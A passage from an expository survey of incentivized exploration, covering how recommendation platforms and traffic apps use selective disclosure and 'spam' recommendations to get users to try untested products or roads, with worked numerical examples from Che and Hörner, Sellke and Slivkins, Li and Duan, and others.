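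Many options make the warm-up harder because an agent told to try a new one can compare it with all the others. In hidden exploration, the agent follows the advice because the planner may have found that the new option looks better than every option tried so far. If ten options have been tried and each independently has an even chance of looking worse than the new one, the chance that all ten look worse is about one in a thousand. Mansour and colleagues conjectured that the difficulty must grow exponentially with the number of options.

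Sellke and Slivkins prove that it often is avoidable. They assume that the options' values are independent.

| What agents believe at the start | Number of agents needed to get every option tried |
| --- | --- |
| Every option could be better than the highest prior mean | Grows in proportion to the number of options |
| Some option could not be | Can grow exponentially with the number of options |
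| Beliefs about two or more options are strong, and their prior means clearly differ | Grows exponentially with the strength of those beliefs |
| Beliefs about only one option are strong | Grows only as a power of the strength of that belief |

The first row covers many natural cases, including any where each option might turn out to be almost perfect. The algorithm that achieves this growth picks one option at random and increases the probability of exploring it as described above. It then uses informed advice about that option to hide its exploration of the others.

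The number of warm-up results that Thompson sampling needs for each option also grows slowly as options are added. It grows at most in proportion to the number of options when each option's prior comes from a fixed list, and only with the logarithm of that number for a common family of priors with limited strength.

An example shows why the second row can require exponentially many agents. Suppose that each familiar option succeeds either 10% or 90% of the time, with even odds, while a new one succeeds either 20% or 40% of the time. An agent told to take the new option could instead pick a familiar one at random. With many familiar options, a random pick almost certainly has a success rate close to 50%, so the new option is very rarely the better choice. Sellke and Slivkins's lower bound then implies that a policy that always gets the new option tried needs at least 25 agents with 10 familiar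 options, about 5,100 with 100, and more than 10^17 with 1,000.

This drawback does not always matter. In the example, the new option is the best one only if every familiar option succeeds 10% of the time. With 10 familiar options, the chance of that is one in 1,024. A planner who wants a high total reward could leave the new option out and lose almost nothing.

The number of agents required grows exponentially with the strength of their beliefs, and this problem is harder to dismiss because it arises even with two options. Suppose agents expect success rates of 60% and 50%, and hold each belief as strongly as if it were based on 100 past results. The same lower bound is about 40 agents. If each belief has the weight of 1,000 results, the bound is several million. No algorithm can avoid this, because agents believe the second option is extremely unlikely to be better.

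Fortunately, a planner who wants people to try something new is often in the situation in the last row. People know a lot about the usual restaurant and very little about the new one, so they are sure how good the usual one is but can easily believe that the new one might be better. Sellke and Slivkins prove this result for a standard family of priors, though it is weaker when many of the new options have higher prior means than the familiar one.

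They also show that when values are independent, apart from a few special priors, a planner can get people to try an option if and only if every other option has some chance of having a true average below the first option's prior mean. The planner can get people to try all such options in a finite time.

### Related options, private tastes and reasons

The assumption of independence excludes many real cases. A diner who likes one Thai restaurant, for example, may well like another. *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024) extends Thompson sampling to options with related values. It also allows agents to have tastes that the planner can't see, and lets the planner give reasons for its advice.

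In this model, an option's expected reward is a sum of features, each multiplied by an unknown weight. The restaurant whose appeal depends on how much a diner likes spice is a simple case. The planner randomly draws a plausible set of weights, as in Thompson sampling, then uses a fixed filter to turn it into a message, such as that the restaurant suits people who like very spicy food. Diners know their own tastes, so they can tell whether to go, and the planner can advise them without knowing what they like.

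Following this advice is the best choice for agents if the warm-up data are good enough, and the amount of data needed again doesn't depend on the length of the queue. But the data must also come from people with varied tastes, as in the spice example. To measure this variety, Kalvit and colleagues find the combination of weights that the data reveal least about, and check how much the data reveal about it.

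This result doesn't require earlier agents to have followed their advice, because the incentives depend only on the warm-up data. In some cases, however, it guarantees only that an agent's expected loss from obeying is very small, so agents must be willing to overlook that loss. It also takes the warm-up data as given, so the planner still has to collect the data by persuading people in some other way or by paying them.

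Sellke and Slivkins asked whether any standard bandit algorithm other than Thompson sampling could work after a warm-up. Kalvit and colleagues show that three can, including the optimistic algorithm UCB. They still consider Thompson sampling the better choice.

Earlier extensions made more restrictive assumptions. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (2023), Sellke studied rewards that are weighted sums of features. According to Kalvit and colleagues, that analysis requires that the planner see each agent's type and that all possible sets of weights be equally likely at the start.

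In *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* (2022), Hu and colleagues consider options made up of several parts. If a dinner has four courses with ten choices for each, there are 10,000 possible dinners but only 40 dishes. When diners report on every dish they eat, the planner can learn about each dish separately without anyone trying most of the dinners. The paper's results for Thompson sampling require the dishes' values to be independent.

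In some problems, each agent passes through several stages, and the action chosen at each stage affects which situation the agent faces next. The planner must then get people to try actions in situations they would not normally reach. To learn about a remote town, for example, a planner must persuade a traveller to take the unattractive road that leads there, and then to stop on arrival. Simchowitz and Slivkins study such problems in *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and develop an algorithm called HiddenHallucination, which Hu and colleagues use to collect the initial data for their own method.

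## How many users can a platform send to an untested product, and when?

A streaming service with thousands of daily users must decide what share of them to send to a new film, and for how long. In their model of gradual learning, Che and Hörner work out the best share at each moment. They call a recommendation "spam" if the platform has not yet found the product to be good. Users may follow spam because they can't tell it from a genuine recommendation.

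### A film with two audiences

Che and Hörner begin with an example in which two equally large groups of users arrive one after the other. A film is worth 1 to everyone if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Users who don't watch it do something else worth c. Suppose c is 0.5 and the film has a 40% chance of being good, so nobody would watch it without advice. Before release, the platform's own research has a 20% chance of confirming that a good film is good, and it never mistakes a bad film for a good one.

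Out of 100 such films, 40 are good, and research confirms 8 of them. The platform recommends these 8 to everyone, and each user gains 0.5 per film, or 4 in total. Of the 92 unconfirmed films, 32 are good and 60 are bad. A user who watched them all would gain 16 from the good ones and lose 30 from the bad, for a net loss of 14. If the platform recommends each unconfirmed film to a random share α of users, the average user loses 14α. Users will follow the advice as long as this loss is no more than 4, so the largest share is 4/14, or about 29%.

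For a prior p₀ and a probability ρ₀ that research confirms a good film, the largest share is

α̂ = (1 − c)ρ₀p₀ / [c(1 − ρ₀p₀) − p₀(1 − ρ₀)]

The platform should use this share only if the second group gains enough from what the first group learns. In the example, the chance that the platform discovers a good film equals the share of the first group who watch it. If the whole first group watched all the unconfirmed films, each member would lose 14, and the platform would discover 32 more good films, worth 16 to each member of the second group. A smaller share reduces the loss and the gain in proportion. Spam therefore raises welfare if the platform gives the second group's rewards at least 14/16, or 87.5%, of the weight it gives the first group's. In that case it should use the full 29%, and otherwise it should not use spam at all. If δ is the weight on the second group, the general condition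 is

p₀ ≥ c / [(1 − ρ₀)(1 + δ)(1 − c) + c]

Better research makes spam more credible but leaves fewer good films for it to discover. If research confirmed 25% of good films instead of 20%, the platform could send 33% of users to an unconfirmed film, but doing so would be worthwhile only if the second group counted at least as much as the first.

### How credibility grows

In the full model, one unit of users arrives per unit of time, and the platform chooses an exploring share α at every moment. A good product produces decisive good news at the rate λ(ρ + α), while a bad one never produces any. Here λ is the rate of news when all users try a good product, and ρ is *background learning*, which doesn't depend on what ordinary users do. It comes from the platform's research or from fans who will try anything of this kind. Users know how long ago the product came out, but they don't see each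 other's choices or results.

Once good news arrives, the platform recommends the product to everyone. Until then, silence is a bad sign, and the platform's belief p that the product is good falls at the rate

dp/dt = −λ(ρ + α)p(1 − p)

Users don't know whether news has arrived, but they can work out how likely it is. The platform's belief is 1 if news has arrived and p if it has not, and these must average out to the prior, p₀. If g is the probability that news has arrived, then g + (1 − g)p = p₀. So g rises as p falls, and a recommendation is more likely to be genuine the longer the product has been out.

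A user who gets a recommendation follows it if the product then has at least a probability c of being good. For a product that users would not try unprompted, with p₀ below c, this limits the exploring share to

α̂ = (1 − c)(p₀ − p) / [(1 − p₀)(c − p)]

At release, p equals p₀ and the largest share is zero, because no news can have arrived yet. The share then grows as users find it more likely that news has arrived.

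In their main numerical example, Che and Hörner set the cost at 2/3, the prior at 1/2, background learning at 1/4, the news rate at 4/5 and the discount rate at 1/10. Solving the equations for these values gives the following path.

| Time since release | Platform's belief if there is no news | Chance that news has arrived | Largest exploring share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
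| 0.5 | 47% | 6% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 12% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| 1.8 | 35% | 23% | 31% |

The platform should use the largest share at every moment until time 1.8, then stop all spam. Exploration therefore starts small and grows until that time.

### When to stop

The platform stops when its belief falls to

p* = c × [1 − rv / (ρ + r(v + 1/λ))]

where r is the discount rate and v = (1 − c)/r is the value to all later users of knowing that the product is good. In the example, v is 3.33 and p* is 6/17, or about 0.35. Putting this belief into the formula for α̂ gives 5/16, so the exploring share never exceeds about 31%.

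At this belief, the loss from one more explorer equals the benefit. The explorer loses c − p, or 0.31, on average. The product is good with probability 0.35, in which case the trial produces news at a rate of 0.8, and that news is worth 3.33. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.94. But background learning would probably have revealed a good product eventually, so finding out now is worth only a third of this, or 0.31.

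A planner whom users had to obey would stop exploring at the same belief as the platform. Once exploration ends, both have only background learning, so one more trial is worth the same to each. But that planner sends everyone to the product from release and reaches the stopping belief at time 0.61, while the platform takes until 1.80. Under full disclosure no user explores, and background learning alone takes until 3.03 to bring the belief down to the same point.

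The slower route uses fewer explorers. By the time the platform stops, its explorers add up to about 0.31 units of users, compared with 0.61 in the first best, because background learning has had more time to work. But good products remain undiscovered for longer. Over the product's whole life, the platform's recommendations raise users' total discounted reward by 2.5% relative to full disclosure, a little over a third of the 6.7% gain in the first best.

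This is much less than in Kremer and colleagues' queue, where one trial reveals everything and advice works almost as well as orders. Here, learning takes time and every product starts with no credibility, so the loss remains no matter how many users arrive.

If p₀ is at or above c, users are willing to try the product unprompted, and the platform can achieve the first best. It recommends the product to everyone until its belief falls to p*. Users learn nothing from this advice, so they remain willing to follow it. Full disclosure would do worse even here, because users would stop as soon as the belief fell below c.

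### Why a cold start needs a seed

If there is no background learning, the platform cannot start exploration. No news can arrive before someone tries the product, so users recognise every recommendation as spam, as in the queue where option 1 was certain to look better. This is the extreme case of the cold-start problem, which is also severe when background learning is slow or the prior is low, because the platform must then build credibility more slowly.

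A little background learning can have a large effect because it makes some recommendations genuine, which lets the platform add spam. The resulting trials produce more news, which makes later recommendations more credible. In the example, doubling background learning from 1/4 to 1/2 raises the largest exploring share at time 0.5 from 10% to 17%. The platform also ends user trials at time 0.55 instead of 1.80, partly because it can rely more on background learning and so stops at a higher belief, 43%.

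Che and Hörner's example of such a seed is Pandora, a music service that pays musicologists to classify songs by about 450 attributes. They also study a platform that chooses how much to spend on research at each moment. In their numerical solution, research is highest at release, when the product looks most promising and users can explore least. Early research also has the most time to build credibility. For a short while after release, the platform does more research than it would under full disclosure, even though users would not explore under full disclosure.

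The cold start can be worse if product creators respond to it. In *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), new creators expect too little early exposure for their effort to matter, so they put in less. New work then tends to be poor, and the platform responds by testing even less of it. The paper proposes guaranteeing new creators some early exposure and paying them a bounty if their work becomes a hit.

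### Starting with the most willing users

Users' tastes, rather than research, can provide the seed. Suppose that a film suits either horror fans or comedy fans, but not both, and nobody knows which. Watching it costs 0.4, and there is a 30% chance that it suits comedy fans. Comedy fans would refuse to try it, but horror fans would watch it willingly because it has a 70% chance of suiting them. If they watch it and none report enjoying it, the chance that it suits comedy fans rises. Once that chance reaches 40%, the platform can recommend the film to both groups.

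Che and Hörner prove that from then on the platform can achieve the first best if the cost is below one half and the platform knows each user's type. This needs no background learning. Comedy fans keep exploring even if the platform's belief later falls below 40%, because they know the platform would have stopped recommending the film to them if it had turned out to suit horror fans. Here the platform starts with a narrow range of users and widens it, rather than increasing the share of identical users.

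*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system at Google based on a similar idea. Recommendation systems usually start with a user and look for suitable items, which puts new items at a disadvantage. This system adds a control that looks for the best users for each new item. In live tests, it improved the targeting of new items and made users more satisfied with them.

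Users may also differ in how much a trial costs them. If the platform can see these costs, it sends spam to a larger share of low-cost users than of high-cost users. It also stops high-cost users' exploration at a lower belief than in the first best, because it can't get enough trials from low-cost users alone.

If the platform cannot see users' costs, spam may not be worth using. Everyone prefers more honest advice, so users who would tolerate less of it have no reason to say so. If the platform keeps the share of spam low enough to convince high-cost users, it sends the others less spam than they would accept. If it raises the share, high-cost users stop following all recommendations, including genuine ones. In their 2015 draft, Che and Hörner prove that full disclosure is the best policy when costs are hidden and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

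### Users who believe everything

Some users are naive and follow recommendations without asking why they got them. If 10% of users are naive, the platform can start recommending an untested product without research or fans. Its best policy begins by spamming everybody with recommendations. Sceptical users ignore them, but naive users try the product, and their trials are as informative as anyone else's. Che and Hörner compare this to the aggressive campaigns that often accompany a new show.

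With the numbers from the main example but no background learning, the blast lasts until time 1.5. By then, naive users have tried the product enough that the platform can send 10% of all users to it, including sceptics. The platform switches to this more selective policy and then increases the share. If more than about 44% of users were naive, it would never switch, because it would get more trials from naive users alone than from the selective policy.

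This policy maximises total welfare, but naive users lose 1/6 each on average during the initial blast. Recommendations carry no information then, so each of these users pays 2/3 for a product that has an even chance of being worth 1.

### Public ratings and private recommendations

Private recommendations work because users don't know what the platform has told other people. On sites such as Yelp, everyone can see a product's current and past ratings. If the platform publicly recommended a product to 10% of users, everyone would realise that the platform had no good news about it, because otherwise it would have recommended the product to all of them.

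The platform must therefore recommend the product to everyone or no one. It can't plan to start at a fixed time either, because good news is very unlikely to arrive at exactly that moment, and users would recognise the recommendation as spam. Che and Hörner show that the best policy is to start at a random time. If there has been no news by time t, the probability that the platform has already started a campaign is

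F(t) = p₀(1 − c)(1 − e^(−λρt)) / [(1 − p₀)c − p₀(1 − c)e^(−λρt)]

In the main example, this probability is 15% at time 1, when the private exploring share would be 20%. It rises to 31% at time 3.03 and stays there, so most products without news never get a campaign. A campaign that starts at time 1 sends every user to the product until time 1.41, when the belief reaches p*. Users keep following the recommendation because they learn nothing new from the fact that it continues.

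Public recommendations slow exploration on average and reduce welfare because users can see past recommendations. If users could see only the current one, the platform could divide each minute into seven parts and recommend the product during one of them, chosen at random. This would send one user in seven to the product, and none of them could tell whether the recommendation was spam.

### Users who can wait

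In the main example, users who arrive before time 1.80 gain nothing on average, because the platform uses their entire benefit for exploration. Users who arrive just afterwards gain 0.08, so anyone who could choose when to visit would wait.

In the film example, suppose the platform and its users value the second period at 90% of the first. Over 100 films, a user who comes early expects 4 − 14α, while one who waits expects 0.9 × (4 + 16α). Users are willing to come early only if α is at most 1.4%, compared with 29% when nobody can wait.

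In the full model, when users can wait, the best policy begins with a blackout unless background learning is so fast that full disclosure is best. During the blackout, the platform recommends nothing, even if it already has good news, so early arrivals wait until it has learned something. It then sends a burst of spam and gradually reduces the share of users it spams, so that nobody gains by waiting longer.

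### When feedback is not decisive

In Che and Hörner's main model, a single piece of good news proves that the product is good. Real reviews are rarely so clear, and the quality of some products shows mainly through bad news. Che and Hörner extend the model to cases where decisive bad news arrives faster than decisive good news. The platform then becomes more optimistic as time passes without news. If the prior is low enough, the platform sends nobody at first and starts spam only once its belief has risen far enough.

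*Information Design for Social Learning on a Recommendation Platform* (Lyu, 2024) allows any kind of inconclusive feedback on a product with a limited lifespan. Products of the same age can receive different feedback, so the platform can recommend the more promising ones instead of recommending all of them to a random share of users. It recommends a product if the estimated probability that the product is good is above a threshold that depends on the product's age.

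Lyu shows that this standard starts high, because users know the platform has learned little, and falls as they come to trust the platform more. It rises again towards the end of the product's life, because fewer users are left to benefit from a trial.

Because the standard falls, a platform that drops a young product after a bad review may bring it back later, even though nobody has tried it in the meantime. In one simulated case, the platform stops recommending a product for periods 3 and 4 of 25 and then resumes. This can't happen with decisive news, since bad news then ends recommendations for good. Lyu also finds that the standard should be lower throughout if users arrive more often or are more likely to leave useful feedback.

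### What if the platform is not benevolent?

These policies assume a benevolent platform. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* defends this common assumption by arguing that a for-profit company's goal is typically close to social welfare. Che and Hörner consider it reasonable for services funded by subscriptions. If such services charge a flat fee and compete for users, the one that offers users the most wins. Users who take a risk on one title also benefit from other people's trials of many others.

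*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) uses Expedia hotel data to compare a ranking designed to maximise consumer welfare with one designed to maximise revenue. Each ranking raised both welfare and revenue compared with Expedia's own, because customers who find hotels they like make more bookings. This gives some support to the assumption that the two goals are similar, but it also means that Expedia could have done better on both. The study does not test whether a platform would explore for the sake of future users.

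A platform paid for each view or sale has a reason to keep spamming for too long. In their 2015 draft, Che and Hörner note that a platform that wanted only to maximise consumption would follow much the same policy but never stop. In their main example, the exploring share would pass 31% and approach 50%. Users would always be only just willing to follow the advice, so on average they would be no better off than without the platform, however much it learned.

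Lyu studies a milder bias, in which the platform cares about its users but also earns a commission. The commission changes only later recommendations, when users trust the platform enough for it to lower its standard further. Early on, users' scepticism already prevents the platform from recommending as much as it would like. A regulator looking for bias would therefore learn more from how a platform treats older products than from how it treats new ones.

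Platforms can also have reasons other than learning to recommend bad matches. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) studies a firm that already knows who will like its product. Suppose the product costs 75 to supply. Picky customers value it at 110 if it suits them and 30 if it doesn't, with even odds, while flexible customers always value it at 90. If the firm recommends it to every picky customer it suits and a third of those it doesn't, a picky customer who gets a recommendation expects a value of 90. The firm can then charge everyone 90. This is its most profitable policy if few enough customers are picky, although every sale to a badly matched customer wastes 45.

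Banning such recommendations can backfire. Suppose 55% of customers are picky. Under a ban, the firm would do best to charge picky customers 110 and sell to flexible ones through a less convenient channel. If that inconvenience costs each flexible customer 10, the ban reduces the total gain from trade by about 3%.

Advertising can have a similar effect. In *Information Design of Online Platforms*, a platform mixes unsuitable products into its recommendations to make sellers compete for prominence. To an outsider, this may look like exploration. Reimers and Waldfogel, in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, call a ranking biased if another ranking would produce a higher weighted sum of consumer and seller surplus. They test for this with data from Amazon, Expedia and Spotify. A test that counts only current surplus could misclassify useful exploration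 as bias.

Even a benevolent platform must be able to commit to limiting spam, as in the restaurant example. Otherwise, the outcome would be the same as under full disclosure. One remedy is to limit the number of recommendations in a way that users can see. Netflix used to recommend ten films to each user, and Pandora's analysts need about 20 minutes to classify a song, which limits how many songs the service can recommend.

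## What changes on roads, where explorers also delay each other?

In the models so far, an explorer affects other people only through what the explorer learns. On a road, the explorer also slows down everyone behind them and frees up space on the road the explorer would otherwise have taken. This happens when Waze sends a driver down a road to collect data, as its president has admitted it sometimes does. If the driver finds that the road is fast, it will stay fast only if not everybody uses it.

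Selfish drivers can therefore use an uncertain road too little or too much. *Recommending Paths*, by Li, Courcoubetis and Duan, studies two routes without congestion, one with a fixed travel cost and one whose cost switches between low and high. Li and Duan (2022) note in *When Congestion Games Meet Mobile Crowdsourcing* that selfish drivers in that model always try the uncertain route too little. With congestion, they find that drivers use it too little when it is probably bad and too much when it is probably good. They call the overuse "over-exploration", although these drivers are only crowding onto the road that looks fastest.

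### A thousand commuters and two roads

This example uses the travel-time formulas from *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games* (Li and Duan, 2024). Every morning, 1,000 drivers choose between two roads. The safe road takes 20 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The risky road takes 10 minutes when clear and 60 when blocked, plus the same extra minute per 100 drivers. Each day, the risky road has a 90% chance of being in the same condition as the day before. Anyone who takes it learns its condition, which an app reports to everyone the next morning.

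| Yesterday's report on the risky road | Expected time there without traffic | Selfish drivers who take it | Drivers a planner would send | Average trip, selfish | Average trip, planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 15 min | 750 | 625 | 22.5 min | 22.2 min |
| Blocked | 55 min | 0 | A few | 30 min | About 30 min |

After a report that the risky road is blocked, everyone takes the safe road, which then takes 30 minutes. With no new reports, the expected time on the risky road gradually falls towards its long-run average of 35 minutes as the old report becomes less relevant. Because this is always longer than 30 minutes, nobody uses the risky road again, even though it is clear on half of all days.

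Suppose the app instead sends 10 of the 1,000 drivers down the risky road each day after a bad report. Each of them expects to lose about 25 minutes, but the other 990 save a few seconds each because the safe road is slightly emptier, so the net loss is about 150 minutes a day. It takes ten days on average to find the road clear, so exploration loses about 1,500 minutes per blockage. The road then stays clear for ten days on average. Each day that follows a clear report saves drivers a total of 7,500 minutes, even if they choose selfishly, so the saving per blockage is about 75,000 minutes.

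Crowding matters much less here. If the planner could also limit the risky road to 625 drivers after a clear report, this would save only about 300 more minutes a day.

The *price of anarchy* is the total travel time when everyone chooses selfishly, divided by the lowest total a planner could achieve. In the example, selfish drivers average 30 minutes in the long run and a planner's drivers about 26.1, so the ratio is 1.15. The price of anarchy of a model is the highest ratio for any values of its parameters. If everyone knows the condition of every road, and delays rise linearly with traffic, it is never more than 4/3. When drivers have to discover the conditions themselves, it can be far higher.

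### One driver at a time

In Li and Duan's 2022 model, one myopic driver arrives in each period and takes the road with the shortest expected delay. Each driver adds a fixed amount to the chosen road's delay, and part of that road's delay carries over to the next driver. The safe road's queue shrinks at a known rate when nobody joins it. A risky road's queue shrinks in good conditions but can grow in bad ones.

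Li and Duan prove that if each period counts ρ times as much as the one before, where ρ is below 1, the price of anarchy is at least 1/(1 − ρ). This is 100 if ρ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. In the worst case, both roads always have the same expected delay, and drivers break the tie by taking the safe one. A single trial would have shown that the other road's queue was about to clear permanently. Selfish drivers therefore suffer the long delay in every period, when under the planner they would suffer it only once.

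*To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2025) extends this to the case where a driver arrives in each period with probability λ. The bound becomes 1/(1 − ρ^(1/λ)), which is about 50 when ρ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5.

Hiding all information does not help. Drivers then rely on long-run averages, so they may join a huge queue on a road that is usually good while the safe road is empty. This makes the price of anarchy infinite for any value of ρ.

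Li and Duan propose *selective disclosure* instead. The platform always recommends the road that is best for the group, but it usually hides the current delays. It reveals them only when the planner wants a driver on the safe road but the driver, knowing just the long-run averages, would take a risky one. Drivers therefore see a huge queue before they join it, but not the delays that would discourage exploration. The price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − ρ/2) if a driver arrives in every period, and never more than 2.

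This guarantee holds only if drivers who can't see the delays follow advice to explore, even when the long-run averages favour the safe road. It can also weaken if drivers check other apps. Li and Duan show that the limit of 2 still holds if at least half of drivers rely on this platform alone. If only a fifth do, the limit can rise to 5.

### Many drivers at once

Li and Duan (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*, study a model in which many myopic drivers arrive in each period, and nobody knows how often the risky roads are bad in the long run. Drivers sometimes report conditions wrongly, so the platform relies on the majority report. Having more drivers on a road therefore improves the information about it but also increases congestion.

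Selfish drivers may never correct a false belief about a road. In one simulation, drivers thought the risky road was bad 66% of the time, when the true figure was 45%. When selfish, they never used it, so their estimate never changed. Under the planner's policy, enough drivers tried the road for the estimate to approach the true figure.

The known loss from selfish choice is smaller in this model. When drivers discover a good road, they fill it until it is as slow as the safe one, which uses up part of the benefit. Li and Duan describe the price of anarchy as greater than 2, but their formula for the lower bound stays below 2 when ρ is below 1 and only approaches 2 in the limit. This proves that selfish choice can nearly double total travel time, but does not rule out a worse result.

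Two simple remedies have an infinite price of anarchy here. The first is to hide all information from drivers, who may then all take a road that is usually good but badly jammed now. The second is to recommend roads by a fixed rule that determines how many drivers to send down each one. A driver told to take a risky road then learns little more than that the platform is sending at least one person there. When there are many drivers, this barely changes each driver's beliefs, so they choose as if they had no advice.

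Li and Duan's solution combines hiding information with random recommendations. In each period, the platform randomly picks some drivers and tells them nothing. It gives the others a random recommendation, which is more likely to be a risky road when that road looks good. The platform adjusts the sizes of the two groups to bring the number of drivers on each road closer to the best number. With M risky roads, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/(2(M + 1)), which is 5/4 for one risky road and 1.1 for four. Li and Duan prove that no policy that uses only information can guarantee a price of anarchy below 5/4.

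Their argument that drivers will follow this advice has a weakness. Their condition makes a recommended road more likely to be good than bad, but a driver also cares how bad it might be. In the commuter example, a road with a 55% chance of being clear has an expected time of 32.5 minutes even without traffic, so a driver would do better on the safe road, which never takes more than 30. The platform would have to recommend bad roads less often than the condition allows.

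### The same drivers every day

Unlike one-time visitors, commuters remember what they saw on earlier trips and can use what they learn now on later ones. In Li and Duan's model of repeated routing, drivers choose between one safe road and N risky roads, and they care about their future trips. This gives them some reason to explore, but the price of anarchy is still infinite whether the platform shares everything, hides everything or gives fixed recommendations.

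When the platform shares everything, the worst case is an extreme version of the commuter example. A blocked road is so slow that nobody wants to risk it again, but a clear one is far faster than the safe road and stays clear for a very long time. After a bad report, selfish drivers use the slow, safe road forever, while the planner keeps sending a tiny number of drivers until one finds a clear road. The loss from selfish choices grows without limit if drivers' time horizon is also much longer than a typical blockage. The loss shrinks as the number of risky roads increases, because drivers are more likely to find at least one of them clear.

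The remedy is to give drivers different advice depending on what they already know. The platform publishes how many drivers used each road yesterday, but not the roads' conditions. Drivers who found a road clear yesterday can choose for themselves, since the platform can't tell them anything new about that road. The platform recommends a risky road to many of the other drivers if it was clear, but to very few if it was blocked. This works like hidden exploration, because a driver who gets the recommendation can be almost sure it is good advice.

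Suppose the commuters' app sends one driver in 1,000 down the risky road after a bad report. If that driver finds it clear, the app recommends the road to 73% of drivers the next day. Before hearing any advice, drivers think there is a 10% chance that yesterday's explorer found the road clear. A recommendation to take it raises that to 99%, and a driver who gets one expects a slightly shorter trip than on the safe road. If all drivers knew the road was clear, 75% would take it, and the two roads would be equally fast. If the app sent that many, drivers would refuse, because they would save no time on a clear road and would still run a small risk of being the next explorer.

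Li and Duan prove that their method reduces the price of anarchy to

1 + 1/(4N + 3)

where N is the number of risky roads. This is 8/7 for one risky road and 16/15 for three, and no other policy that uses only information can guarantee less.

The remaining loss comes from crowding. Suppose one risky road takes no time when empty and 10 minutes when all the drivers use it. The safe road takes 10 minutes when empty, and traffic slows it by the same amount. If the risky road is almost certain to stay clear, all the selfish drivers take it, and each trip lasts 10 minutes. A planner would move a quarter of them to the safe road. Their trips would take 12.5 minutes and everyone else's 7.5, for an average of 8.75, so selfish routing takes 8/7 as long on average. The platform cannot move drivers this way by withholding information, because everyone drove the risky road yesterday and knows it is clear.

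### Simulations with real traffic data

Li and Duan test their three methods in simulations based on traffic data from Baidu Maps, a Chinese navigation service. The table shows how much total travel costs exceeded those under the planner's policy.

| Model | Route | Share everything | Hide everything | Proposed method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One driver at a time | Shanghai Station to Shanghai Tower | More than 100% | More than 180% | Up to 20% |
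| Many drivers at once | Palace Museum to National Stadium, Beijing | About 90% | About 125% | Less than 5% |
| The same drivers every day | Two starting points to the Bund, Shanghai | About 20% | About 40% | Less than 5% |

These results suggest that the proposed methods also do well outside the worst cases. But only the road conditions come from real data. The simulated drivers behave as the models assume, so the tests cannot show whether real drivers would follow the advice.

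The "share everything" column also may not reflect how existing apps perform. Li and Duan assume that Waze and Google Maps always recommend the currently fastest route, but the Waze president's admission suggests that at least one of them has done some exploring.

### To explore a bad road, ration a good one

If a platform wants commuters to explore a road that is probably bad, it has to limit how many others can use the road if it turns out to be good. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (Meigs, Parise and colleagues, 2020) shows why. An explorer accepts a slow trip today for the chance of a fast one tomorrow. If everyone hears that the road is clear, the resulting congestion reduces the explorer's reward.

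In a numerical example, 40 drivers travel on two days. The safe road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for each driver on it, or 50 minutes if all 40 use it. The risky road takes 0.9 minutes for each driver on it if it is good and 150 minutes for each driver if it is bad, and its condition is the same on both days. At most one driver explores the risky road on the first day, because a second driver would double the travel time for both.

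Suppose the road has a 54% chance of being good. On the first day, a lone explorer then expects to spend 69.5 minutes on it, compared with 50 on the safe road. The table shows the results of four policies, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Policy for the second day | Does anyone explore on the first day? | Drivers on the risky road on the second day, if it is good | Average time over both days |
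| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone learns the road's condition | No | – | 100 min |
| Only the explorer learns it | Yes | 1 | 98.3 min |
| The planner also sends some others if the road is good | Yes | 15 | 87.1 min |
| The planner can give orders | Yes | 24 | 85.1 min |

If everyone learned that the road was good, 26 drivers would take it on the second day. The explorer would then expect to travel for about 105 minutes over the two days, compared with 100 if everybody stayed on the safe road, and so would not explore. The explorer's expected time is 99.8 minutes with 15 drivers on the good road and 100.3 with 16, so the explorer will go only if the planner limits the good road to 15 drivers. That is fewer than would be best for the group on that day.

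The limit depends on how promising the road looks. If it had a 56% chance of being good, the planner could send 22 drivers. At 57% or above, someone would explore even if everyone learned the result. Below 50%, nobody would explore under any information policy, because even having the good road to themselves would not be enough reward. A planner who could give orders would have drivers explore at any chance above about 5%.

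When drivers travel every day and the risky road's condition keeps changing, the planner also has to satisfy the drivers it leaves on the safe road. Suppose the safe road takes 30 minutes however many drivers use it, while the risky road takes one minute per driver when clear. Under full disclosure, 30 drivers take the risky road when it is clear, so their trip also takes 30 minutes. Drivers have no reason to explore because finding the road clear saves nobody any time.

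The planner would prefer to have 15 drivers on the clear road, each with a 15-minute trip. But the drivers on the safe road can see how many cars took the other road. When they see 15, they know it was clear, and any one of them could switch the next day and have a 16-minute trip.

Meigs and colleagues solve this with a rule that changes as drivers learn the road's condition. After a bad report, the planner sends one randomly chosen explorer. On the first day after a clear report, it sends the number of drivers that is best for the group, because the others don't yet know that the road has cleared. After that day, it sends more than that if necessary to make switching less attractive to drivers still on the safe road. If anyone disobeys, the planner discloses everything from then on, so nobody can expect to do better than 30 minutes a day.

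The planner also draws lots again for places on the fast road after each blockage, so drivers on the safe road can expect a turn later. The more they value future trips, the fewer extra drivers the planner needs to add, and the closer total travel time gets to what the planner could achieve by giving orders. The proof requires that the fast road does not stay clear forever, and that after a bad report, a lone explorer's expected trip is less than a sixth longer than the trip on the safe road.

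## What if people know more than the planner, or do not trust it?

A planner can't hide everything it would like to. Drivers can count the cars on the other road, for example, and people hear from friends. People may also hold beliefs that the planner doesn't know about, or doubt that it is following its announced policy. Any of these can stop them from taking its advice.

### What persuasion takes for granted

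In the running example, option 1 is worth between −1 and 5, option 2 is worth between −5 and 5, and only the planner sees what agent 1 got from option 1. Suppose the planner recommends option 2 to agent 2 whenever option 1 gave agent 1 less than 0.9. Given that recommendation, agent 2 expects −0.05 from option 1 and 0 from option 2, and so chooses option 2.

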